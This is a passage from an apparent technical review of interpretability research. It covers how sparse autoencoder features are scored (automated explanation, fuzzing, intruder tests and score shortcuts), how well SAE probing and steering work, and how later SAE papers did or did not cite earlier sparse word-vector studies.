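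Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to sparse autoencoders in four steps:

1. They took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and recorded the feature's activity on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. They found the 20 fragments with the highest activity and gave five of them to GPT-4, with the numbers. GPT-4 wrote a description of when the feature fires.
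3. They gave GPT-3.5 the description and ten other fragments, five with high activity and five chosen at random from those where the activity varied. GPT-3.5 predicted a number for each token.
4. They computed the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers over all 640 tokens. This is the feature's score.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activity, and 0 means they don't track it. Because correlation ignores scale, doubling every prediction doesn't change the score. Other researchers, including O'Neill and colleagues in their comparison of encoders, have the model predict only whether the feature fires and score the predictions with F1.

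OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had a description that scored at least 0.8 on this kind of test. Most of the rest scored poorly.

Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features of a dictionary for layer 1 of Pythia-70M. The dictionary's order is arbitrary, so nobody chose these five for their scores.

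| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

For each dictionary, 150 autoencoder features were compared with four alternatives: the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, PCA, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activity is as far as possible from a bell curve. The autoencoders' features scored far higher for interpretability in the early layers, but they were about level with ICA by layer 4 and hardly better than the alternatives in the last layer. The raw coordinates were no easier to interpret than random directions. In the MLP layers, many features scored higher than the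 neurons.

ICA converges slowly, so Cunningham and colleagues gave it only about 4 million residual-stream activations, which may have hurt its results. They also suggest that the late layers may have done badly because features there are best described by their effect on the output, and GPT-4 received only the text that activated them.

### What each test can miss

An intrusion test measures whether a feature is coherent without needing a name for it, while automated interpretation measures whether a particular name predicts the feature's activity. A low automated interpretation score can therefore mean that the feature is incoherent or that the name is bad. For example, before Bricken and colleagues worked out the rule behind their third base64 feature, any name they gave it would have scored badly, even though the feature was coherent.

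Features also get wrong names in practice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that almost perfectly separates Italian subjects from others, with an AUC of 0.989. (AUC is the chance that a positive example gets a higher value than a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The feature's automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

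A feature's description can also fit the text it was based on but be too broad for other text. Another feature in the same study had the description "mentions of living rooms" and detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. The feature does not fire on the French phrase, so it responds to the English words more than to the idea.

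Vague names score better than they should because of how researchers choose the test fragments. Suppose a feature fires only on "lawyer", once in 10,000 tokens, and its description is "legal terms", which fits ten times as many tokens. On a large sample of ordinary text, predictions based on this description would have a correlation of only about 0.32 (the square root of one tenth) with the feature's activity. But five random fragments contain 320 tokens, and on average only about 0.3 of these would be a legal term other than "lawyer", so the random half of the test usually won't reveal the mistake. The highly active half may reveal it if the passages about lawyers also mention judges. Overly broad descriptions were a problem from the start, as Bills and colleagues reported.

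Testing only on random text would be fairer with a large enough sample, but in a small one most features would hardly fire. Cunningham and colleagues tried this kind of test and got much lower scores, although their features still beat the alternatives, especially in early layers.

None of these tests measures what a feature does to the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which could help the model prepare for a capital letter or count sentences. The name "full stops" would predict its activity equally well in both cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2 XL neurons fired on all the text covered by GPT-4's descriptions and on nothing else. It also changed the neurons' activity to test whether they carried the described concepts in the model's computation. Even the most confident descriptions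 had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or none of the effect the descriptions implied. These results do not carry over directly to dictionary features, because neurons are often polysemantic.

### Cheaper scores

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use simpler questions. In detection scoring, a language model reads the description and an excerpt, then judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description.

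*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared these scores with human ones. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.69, followed by simulation (the token-by-token prediction) at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. By this measure, fuzzing and detection did about as well as simulation or better while taking less compute, though none of the three is very close to human judgement.

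An even cheaper method compares the embedding of the description with the embeddings of excerpts, and costs about $50 for 100,000 features. At that rate, scoring descriptions for all 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary would cost about $17,000, excluding the cost of writing them. Murphy and colleagues paid people three cents per dimension for three answers. At that price, 34 million features would cost about $1 million and require 102 million answers.

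*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports moderate median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. More specific features tended to score higher. One of the paper's descriptions of English-specific features covers pronouns, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs, lists, references, repetitions and hesitations, so it would fit most English text.

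### Good scores without reading the name

A score is evidence for a name only if it would be lower without the name. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, checked this using 500 random features of GPT-2 small, with 1,001 stored fuzzing runs, from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their descriptions and scores. The positive examples were 17-token excerpts, and in 91.3% of them the feature's peak was on the ninth token, because the software cuts the excerpt around the peak.

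Chen's rule was to answer "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked, without reading the description or the text. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the features. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies on positive and negative examples, so guessing gives 0.5.) The site does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. If the marks in the negative examples were instead at random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer clearly beat the language models. But a rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969, and this score doesn't depend on their positions.

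Simulation has a different shortcut. The test mixes excerpts where the feature is very active with random ones, so a predictor can gain a lot by knowing which excerpts are which. Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

r_w is the correlation between predicted and true activity within excerpts, and r_b is the correlation between their excerpt averages. η² is the share of the variation in true activity that comes from differences between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that gives every token in an excerpt the same value has η̂ = 1. The first term is then zero, and the score is r_b η, which can be as high as η.

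In OpenAI's data for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. A predictor that knew each excerpt's average exactly, but nothing about individual tokens, would therefore have scored higher than GPT-4. OpenAI's files list the most active excerpts first, and a rule that predicted activity on the first five scored 0.227. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, so its exact score is somewhat optimistic.

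These results do not show that the language models used the shortcuts. In the few fuzzing examples where the position of the mark pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it. To test whether descriptions help when position is uninformative, Chen cut excerpts from ordinary text at random places. A commercial model called Jev then predicted activity with a correlation of 0.331 when it had the right descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them among features. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. Many descriptions therefore contain information about their features, but a published score of 0.84 is hard to interpret without the score of the best rule that ignores the description.

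The good scores of random transformers are a separate problem, because the names of their features may be accurate regardless of how researchers build the test.

### Intruder tests for language models

Paulo and Belrose (2025) returned to the intruder test in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, with language models as well as people looking for the intruder. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and tell active examples from inactive ones, even if the feature has no short description.

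A newer intruder test uses TopK autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs of four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Each question shows five excerpts of 32 tokens. The feature is active in four of them, with the active tokens highlighted, and the fifth is an intruder with random tokens highlighted. The four active excerpts come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activity, which can be any tenth from the weakest to the strongest. This fixes one weakness of the older tests, which used only each feature's strongest words.

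The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features and got 65% right, where guessing would get 20%. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. For the strongest activations, it was 78%. This is the fairest figure to compare with SPINE's 68 to 75%, because SPINE's test also used only the highest activations in each dimension. The two are still only roughly comparable, since SPINE's crowdworkers judged single words and the researchers judged highlighted passages.

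Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The correlation for fuzzing was 0.69, but in that comparison the model and the people were not doing exactly the same task. People scored higher than Claude on most features. Paulo and Belrose take this as a good sign because it suggests that the model does not rely on patterns too convoluted for people to see. A weaker model is not a substitute, since Llama 3.1 8B got only 27% right.

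In another version of the test, all five excerpts activate the feature, but one, the intruder, comes from a different part of its activation range. If a feature had a single meaning and were either on or off, activation strength would carry no information, and accuracy would stay near 20%. When four excerpts came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. With the strengths reversed, it did so only about 13% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features can't be both binary and monosemantic. A plain scale of intensity would not explain the results either, because the intruder should then be equally hard to find in both cases. Weak activations may often mean something different from strong ones, and a test that uses only top activations would miss this difference.

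### Sparse word vectors in other programs

The other way to judge a dictionary is to test its codes on language tasks. Faruqui and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on word vectors for six tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or the type of a question. They also measured how well the vectors matched human ratings of word similarity. Averaged over all seven tasks and four kinds of vector, the dense originals scored 71.0, the sparse codes 75.2 and the binary codes 75.8. The weakest vectors gained the most. For example, one 48-dimensional set rose from 63.8% to 79.2% on question type. Codes did worse than the originals only on word similarity, where those made from skip-gram vectors scored 41.7 against 43.6.

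The gain may come more from the longer vectors than from the meaning of the atoms. When Faruqui and colleagues turned the dense vectors into zeros and ones without making them longer, the average fell to 69.0. For GloVe, performance rose with the number of atoms up to ten per dimension, after which the benefit began to shrink.

Sparse coding may also help sentence classifiers because it adds a nonlinear step before the word vectors are averaged. Applying a linear classifier to an average of word vectors gives the same result as applying it to each word and averaging the scores. The nonlinear step acts much like a hidden layer in a network, so the classifier can use distinctions it could not draw from the dense vectors. Another nonlinear expansion to 3,000 dimensions might have helped as well, but Faruqui and colleagues did not test one.

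Subramanian and colleagues ran a similar set of tasks. SPINE did better than the original dense vectors on six of seven tasks for GloVe but on only three of seven for word2vec. On word2vec, people found the intruder in 75% of SPINE's dimensions and 42% of those from Faruqui and colleagues' method, yet that method did better than SPINE on five of the seven tasks.

More coherent dimensions are not always more useful. With 2,000 or more hidden units, SPINE became more coherent but much worse at the tasks. Subramanian and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, a vector with one dimension for each word in the vocabulary would be perfectly easy to read. But it would give a classifier no information about which words are alike.

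### Probing with SAE features

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect something, such as whether a text is about sport. Kantamneni and colleagues expected sparse autoencoders to improve probes, especially when data is scarce or noisy, because a few features that each stand for a concept should be a good starting point. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets and used the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression.

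They imagined a researcher who picks the best method for each dataset using validation data, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the choices improved the result on test data. Simply counting wins would not have been enough, because someone who tries many autoencoders will sometimes get a good result by luck. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result would be slightly worse. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, or with up to half of the labels wrong. When the test data differed from the training data, for example because it was in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression, as happened with the "living room" feature.

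In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a small advantage for SAE features on one dataset, using each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text instead of its activity at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same maximum, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the competing methods a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper mentions 60, so the differences depend on only a few datasets. Still, most of the apparent gain came from reading the whole text, which does not require a dictionary.

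Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar outcome in March 2025, when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request missing from its training data. Probes on a small number of SAE features did clearly worse on those unfamiliar requests. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

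These results seem to contradict Faruqui and colleagues', but the two studies encoded different inputs. Faruqui and colleagues' classifiers used averages of static word vectors, where a nonlinear step could add something. The last token's activation in a large transformer has already passed through many nonlinear layers that combine information from the whole text. A sparse code of that activation can mostly only lose information, and Kantamneni and colleagues kept at most 128 of the code's features. Their probes improved with more features and with autoencoders that were less sparse. They also tried eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024, and the slight improvement with newer designs was not statistically significant.

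One reply is that probing is the wrong use for a dictionary, because anyone who trains a probe already knows what to look for, whereas a dictionary can reveal things nobody thought to label. *Position* (2025) recommends looking for such things in its full title, which continues "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns". Kantamneni and colleagues' study contains two examples of such discoveries.

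The first example uses CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled "grammatical". Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, the feature did much better than logistic regression. In the second example, a feature for full stops was surprisingly good at separating ChatGPT's writing from people's, with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

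In both cases, the researchers later found that they could have noticed the problem by checking where an ordinary probe was most active. They still found it first through the feature, and such searches are convenient because a library of features with descriptions already exists. A dictionary can also separate several reasons for the same answer, while an ordinary probe gives one direction per question. Matthews and colleagues' unexpected feature for beet sugar is a better example of a discovery, because they had no label for it on which to train a probe.

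Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage, so a poor result on their test does not show that the features are wrong. But the evidence from 2026 has not strengthened the case for probing. In Korznikov and colleagues' comparison, autoencoders with partly random atoms did almost as well at sparse probing as fully trained ones.

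### Steering with SAE features

Steering is a more direct test of whether features can be used to control a model's behaviour. The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) compares ways of making a language model bring a given concept into its answers. It found that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders (SAEs). When they selected and labelled features with their own method, SAE steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, which adapts a model by training a small set of extra weights. This suggests that much of the earlier deficit came from choosing features by poor labels, not from the atoms themselves. Steering with a mislabelled feature pushes the model towards the wrong concept, even if the feature cleanly represents some other concept.

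Jørgensen and Hansen's method is supervised, meaning that it uses examples labelled with the concept. Sparse autoencoders were attractive partly because they need no labels, and anyone who has labelled examples can also use LoRA. The rebuttal therefore shows that the dictionaries contain good steering directions, but not that automatic descriptions are enough to find them. However, Jørgensen and Hansen report that the parts of their method based on interpretability alone select features that are "surprisingly causal" of their labels.

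There is evidence that steering may not need very sparse codes, contrary to an earlier finding. Similarly, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the least sparse autoencoders worked best for probing. Murphy and colleagues wanted only a few properties per word because people seemed to describe things that way. A code that is easy for people to read may need to be sparser than one that works well for steering or probing.

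## Which earlier findings were cited, found again or passed over

Murphy and colleagues argued for sparse, positive codes in 2012, more than a decade before sparse autoencoders made such codes routine in interpretability. The autoencoder researchers don't appear to have taken the idea from them. Six publications that shaped the newer work, dated 2022 to 2024, don't mention Murphy and colleagues in their reviews of earlier work. Later papers on word vectors and BERT gave them more credit, though how much varied by team and date.

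### The record of citations

In the table, "yes" means the newer publication cites the older one, and "no" means it doesn't. "Not in review" means the older work is missing from the newer paper's related-work section.

| Older work | Elhage and colleagues (2022) | Conjecture (2022) | Cunningham and colleagues (2023) | Bricken and colleagues (2023) | Templeton and colleagues (2024) | Gao and colleagues (2024) |
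|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues (2012) | no | no | no | not in review | no | not in review |
| Faruqui and colleagues (2015) | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Arora and colleagues (2016) | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Subramanian and colleagues (2017) | no | no | no | yes | yes | not in review |
| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | no | no | no | yes | yes | not in review |
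| Yun and colleagues (2021) | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only the BERT paper reached every team after 2022. The word-vector papers reached Anthropic in 2023 and, among these six publications, stayed there.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues cited a 2019 paper by Brian Cheung, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and others on storing many models in one network. They didn't cite the 2019 word-factor paper, which the same three researchers wrote with Juexiao Zhang.

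Researchers may have read a paper they didn't cite. Conjecture's researchers said they were sharing preliminary results quickly, so their short reference list is no surprise. They thanked Trenton Bricken for comments, and ten months later he was first author of a paper that cites five of the six older works. Hoagy Cunningham's 2023 paper cites one of the six, but Cunningham is also an author of the 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, which cites five.

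A citation doesn't prove influence either. In one passage, Bricken and colleagues compare their features with those in the literature. They match their base64 and all-capitals features to neurons from Anthropic's earlier models, and a German detector to one from another dictionary-learning project. They also match features for Australia and Canada to "region neurons" in a model of images and text. They don't compare any feature with a word factor or with one of Yun and colleagues' BERT factors, though one of those BERT factors responds to places in the United States.

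### What the authors said about their predecessors

Bricken and colleagues give the fullest account of earlier work. They write that early studies decomposed word embeddings, citing Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian, Zhang and Panigrahi, each with colleagues, and then cite Yun and colleagues' work on transformers. They credit Conjecture with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches. For the wider connections to sparse coding, they refer readers to the related-work section of the 2022 paper on toy models. That section covers compressed sensing (recovering sparse signals from few measurements) and theories of the brain, but its only point about word vectors is that they have meaningful directions.

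Templeton and colleagues trace dictionary learning back to Olshausen and Field and then list papers that applied it to embeddings, but they omit Panigrahi and colleagues. They write that many of these papers "prefigured modern thinking on superposition", often in different language. But Arora and colleagues did use the term, writing of word senses in "linear superposition", and the subtitle of the BERT paper calls an embedding a "linear superposition of transformer factors".

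Gao and colleagues trace a different history, from signal processing in 1993 through Olshausen and Field and a series of autoencoders to Yun and colleagues' work on language models in 2021. Cunningham and colleagues write that only a limited number of earlier works had learned such dictionaries in pretrained models, and they name two, Yun and colleagues' and Conjecture's. That may be fair if static word vectors don't count as a pretrained model. But when Cunningham and colleagues mention similar methods in other domains, their example is the visual cortex, not word vectors.

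Two of these papers also misdescribe Yun and colleagues' work on BERT. Gao and colleagues list it among applications of sparse autoencoders to language models. Templeton and colleagues do the same in their introduction, though they call it dictionary learning in their review. Yun and colleagues used no encoder and instead computed every code with the solver FISTA. A reader who relied on either list would not learn that anyone had already run a solver on a transformer's activations. This matters because some researchers have now gone back to solvers.

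Soon after Cunningham and colleagues announced their paper on a research forum, a reader pointed out that it seemed to have no related-work section and that most citations in its introduction were to other safety teams. The reader listed several papers on sparsity in neural networks. One author replied that they had searched the literature on sparse coding and found little beyond Yun and colleagues' work, admitted to "a big hole in my knowledge", and promised to add background.

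The paper now has a related-work section, which cites three papers from the reader's list, on sparse attention, neurons trained to be interpretable, and the compression of image networks. The reader had complained about missing literature, but their list also left out the most closely related part, the work on word vectors.

Some people in the field knew of the BERT paper well before sparse autoencoders became common. *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, an undated informal note, was written when Anthropic's public results covered only toy models. Its author calls Yun and colleagues' work the most promising to date in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer networks. The author had begun to adapt the BERT code for GPT models but lacked the computing power to train a dictionary.

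Some publications outside these six also cite the older papers. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which studies a transformer that plays the board game Othello, cites Arora and colleagues and a paper on sparse overcomplete word vectors. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) cites Subramanian and colleagues alongside Cunningham and colleagues as two examples of one method for studying a language model's neurons. This description fits the older paper only loosely, because that paper decomposed finished word vectors.

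### Sums of senses and superposition

Arora and colleagues claimed that a word's vector is a sum of its senses. This is close to Elhage and colleagues' superposition hypothesis, but only the superposition hypothesis requires features to be inactive most of the time and to interfere with each other.

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, the idea of superposition in neural networks came from research on neurons that respond to unrelated things and from Cheung and colleagues' paper on storing many models in one network. Two years later Templeton and colleagues, who include several of the same people, traced the modern idea to early work on embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Gabriel Goh, who had written an essay on the subject in 2016. Anthropic's researchers probably rediscovered the idea by studying neurons and recognised the earlier version afterwards.

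Later work also discussed ambiguous words. Elhage and colleagues suggested that early neurons in a transformer may respond to so many things because they must distinguish different readings of one token, such as "die" in English, German and Dutch. Bricken and colleagues used "die" to explain why a model might have separate features for one token in different contexts. The problem is the same as with "tie", except that the senses belong to different languages. *ICA Lens* (2026), which uses independent component analysis instead of a sparse dictionary, takes a paragraph where "bank" means a financial institution twice and the edge of a river twice, and follows how the word's representation splits into components from layer to layer.

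In the closing discussion of their 2019 paper on word vectors, Zhang and colleagues call it a fundamental open question why word factors add up linearly. They guess that each factor reflects one subcategory of the contexts in which a word appears, and they cite a 2014 paper by Levy and Goldberg for a possible explanation. The discussion doesn't mention Arora and colleagues, who had derived a similar answer in 2016 by averaging over a word's contexts.

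### SPINE and the sparse autoencoder

Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder called SPINE on word vectors in 2017. Conjecture's report doesn't mention it and presents the autoencoder as one of the simplest and most scalable methods of sparse coding. An Anthropic researcher commented under the report that they had been working on very similar things, also with autoencoders. So at least two teams arrived at the design in 2022 without citing SPINE as their source. Sparse autoencoders were already widely known by then, so this was not quite a reinvention. Gao and colleagues list examples from 2007, 2013 and 2014.

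Subramanian and colleagues added noise to their inputs during training. Conjecture's researchers also tried noise, on artificial data, and reported in an appendix that it led the autoencoder to the true features, as the L1 penalty did. They dropped it because the features usually matched the true ones very slightly less well than with the L1 penalty alone, and because the right amount of noise was harder to find than the right penalty. They took the idea from a 2022 paper by Bricken and others.

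In SPINE, Subramanian and colleagues tried an L1 penalty and found that their own loss worked better. This was the paper's most useful finding, but Bricken and colleagues don't mention it, though they credit SPINE with using a sparse autoencoder to find factors. They trained with L1 and named alternatives only as future work. SPINE's loss would have been worth testing, though it might have failed at their scale because it was built for word vectors, with a target activity of 0.15, far higher than that of a typical feature in a language model.

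Shrinkage has a similar history, but later authors did trace it to its source. In a comment added after the 2023 papers, a researcher who co-wrote Conjecture's report predicted that the L1 penalty would make coefficients too small, and said that others had seen this privately. A reader who had thought L1 was exactly the right penalty agreed after working through a one-number example.

Gao and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by the statistician Robert Tibshirani for the shrinkage effect, and three older versions of the refitting procedure they use to measure it. They do not cite Arora and colleagues, whose 2016 work on language avoided the problem by limiting the number of atoms used for each word.

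### One dictionary for all layers

Yun and colleagues' shared dictionary is the clearest case of an idea that later authors described correctly but didn't adopt. Cunningham and colleagues note that their approach resembles Yun and colleagues', which uses one dictionary for all residual stream layers, but they train a separate dictionary for each layer. When they traced the causes of their closing-parenthesis feature, they observed that many features in different layers represented similar things and often pointed in similar directions. We would expect this if Yun and colleagues were right to share dictionary atoms across layers.

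Templeton and colleagues describe features smeared across layers as a problem that they don't yet know how to solve, and they don't discuss the shared dictionary there. The crosscoder addresses the problem, but its design is close to the reverse of the older one. If xₗ is the activation at layer l, the two models are

Yun and colleagues: xₗ ≈ Dαₗ

crosscoder: xₗ ≈ Dₗα

Crosscoders address a problem related to Yun and colleagues', but with a different method, so they are not a rediscovery. Yun and colleagues' model has one set of atoms for all layers and a new code at every layer, while a crosscoder has one code for all layers and a new set of atoms at every layer. If a feature appears at layer 2 in one sentence and only at layer 8 in another, Yun and colleagues' codes can record the difference directly. A crosscoder feature can't, because the lengths of its atoms fix its relative strength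 across layers for every sentence. However, a crosscoder can represent a feature whose direction changes from layer to layer, which the older model would have to split among several atoms.

### Common words and single-token features

Bricken and colleagues explained the single-token features in their smaller dictionaries, such as the one for "P", as merged versions of finer features. They mentioned a similar observation in another project's report but not Yun and colleagues, who had corrected for word frequency.

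Bricken and colleagues did not correct for word frequency. They drew 250 tokens from each of 40 million texts and weighted every token equally in the loss, so an atom for a common word can lower the loss even if it describes nothing interesting in the model.

Their control experiment gives some support to this second explanation. The network with shuffled weights had more single-token features than the trained one, and these fired more consistently on the same token, even when only weakly active. Bricken and colleagues say this fits the hypothesis that dictionary learning picks up features of the dataset instead of the transformer's own representations. Single-token features also distorted their automated test because they are trivial to describe. The shuffled network's features had a higher median score than the trained network's, although people who rated the features by hand preferred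 the trained ones. Heap and colleagues drew wide attention to the weakness of such scores in 2025, but this 2023 appendix already contained a version of the result.

Bricken and colleagues did not use the older correction, although it was available and relevant. It is unclear whether it would have helped, because giving every word equal weight might only have replaced atoms for "the" with atoms for rare surnames.

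### Positive coefficients

Murphy and colleagues required positive coefficients because people seem to store the properties a thing has rather than those it lacks. In a sparse autoencoder, ReLU imposes the same constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 1975 paper on a model of visual learning for ReLU, while Conjecture's researchers give a reason for the constraint itself, citing a 2022 result that autoencoders recover the true features under certain constraints, including sparsity and positive activity. The newer researchers therefore arrived at the constraint without using the psychological argument.

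Murphy and colleagues had treated positivity as a claim about meaning that could be wrong, but this view was lost in later work. Templeton and colleagues give a relevant example, a feature that fires on dialogue and seems to represent the idea of an assistant. Its coefficient can never be negative in normal use, but they set it to minus two times its maximum and asked Claude who it was. Claude answered that it was a person who was there to help. This single example is weak evidence that a negative coefficient can also be meaningful, which Murphy and colleagues' model deliberately ruled out.

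### Intruder tests

Neither of Anthropic's two papers used the word-intrusion test to measure whether features were interpretable. Bricken and colleagues had people score features out of 14. Raters wrote an interpretation of each feature, then scored their confidence in it, how well it fitted the strongest activations and the effects on the output, and how specific it was. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well a text matched a feature's description. Unlike the word-intrusion test, both methods need a description of the feature first, as does the one Cunningham and colleagues used.

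The intruder test would also have avoided a problem Bricken and colleagues had when they tried to correct their automated score for having chosen test examples where the feature was active. The principled correction gives random examples a weight of 1 and chosen ones a weight proportional to how often the feature fires. Since most features fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, nearly all the weight goes to text where the feature is inactive. A description that predicts zero almost everywhere then scores well, and one with even a few false alarms scores badly. An intruder test always shows a fixed number of active examples and one intruder, so the feature's rarity does not affect the score.

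Researchers passed over the test for the first two years of the newer literature, until Paulo and Belrose applied it to language models in 2025.

### The complaint about overlooked work

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that interpretability researchers in AI safety were too isolated from related fields and tended to rename existing ideas. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe a split between an older community that studied language models within natural language processing and a separate one that calls its work mechanistic. The citation table fits their account fairly well, but the split was not complete, since Anthropic's 2023 paper cites most of the word-vector work by name.

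The usual explanation for passing over earlier work is that the newer researchers had a different problem. Bricken and colleagues argue this about research on disentanglement, in which researchers try to give each property of the data its own dimension. They normally look for no more properties than there are dimensions, whereas superposition implies that there are more. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't separate the newer work from all the word-vector papers, because Faruqui and colleagues had already used dictionaries with more elements than the word vectors had dimensions.

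The rest of the reply, that the motives differ and so do the tests that follow from them, is much stronger. Gao and colleagues, for instance, asked how much of a model's performance survives when only the explained parts are kept. They replaced each feature's activity in GPT-2 small with the activity predicted by a simple explanation, a set of token patterns, then rebuilt the activations and ran the rest of the model. The model then predicted text better than it could have from pairs of neighbouring tokens alone, and its predictions improved with larger and sparser dictionaries. Nobody could have run this test on a table of GloVe vectors, because it has no later layers to run.

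But a new motive justifies only some of the omissions. Researchers building a dictionary for any purpose face the questions of whether L1 is a good penalty, how much common words should count, and whether a feature is coherent before anyone names it.

It's hard to say how much time better reading of earlier work would have saved. The Conjecture author who discussed shrinkage guessed that publishing Conjecture's report early had brought the research forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. Two teams used that report within a year, and it had the same motive, the same kind of data and nearly the same network as their own work. The papers on word vectors were further from what those teams needed, so reading them would probably have done more to improve the details of the first sparse autoencoders than to make them appear sooner.
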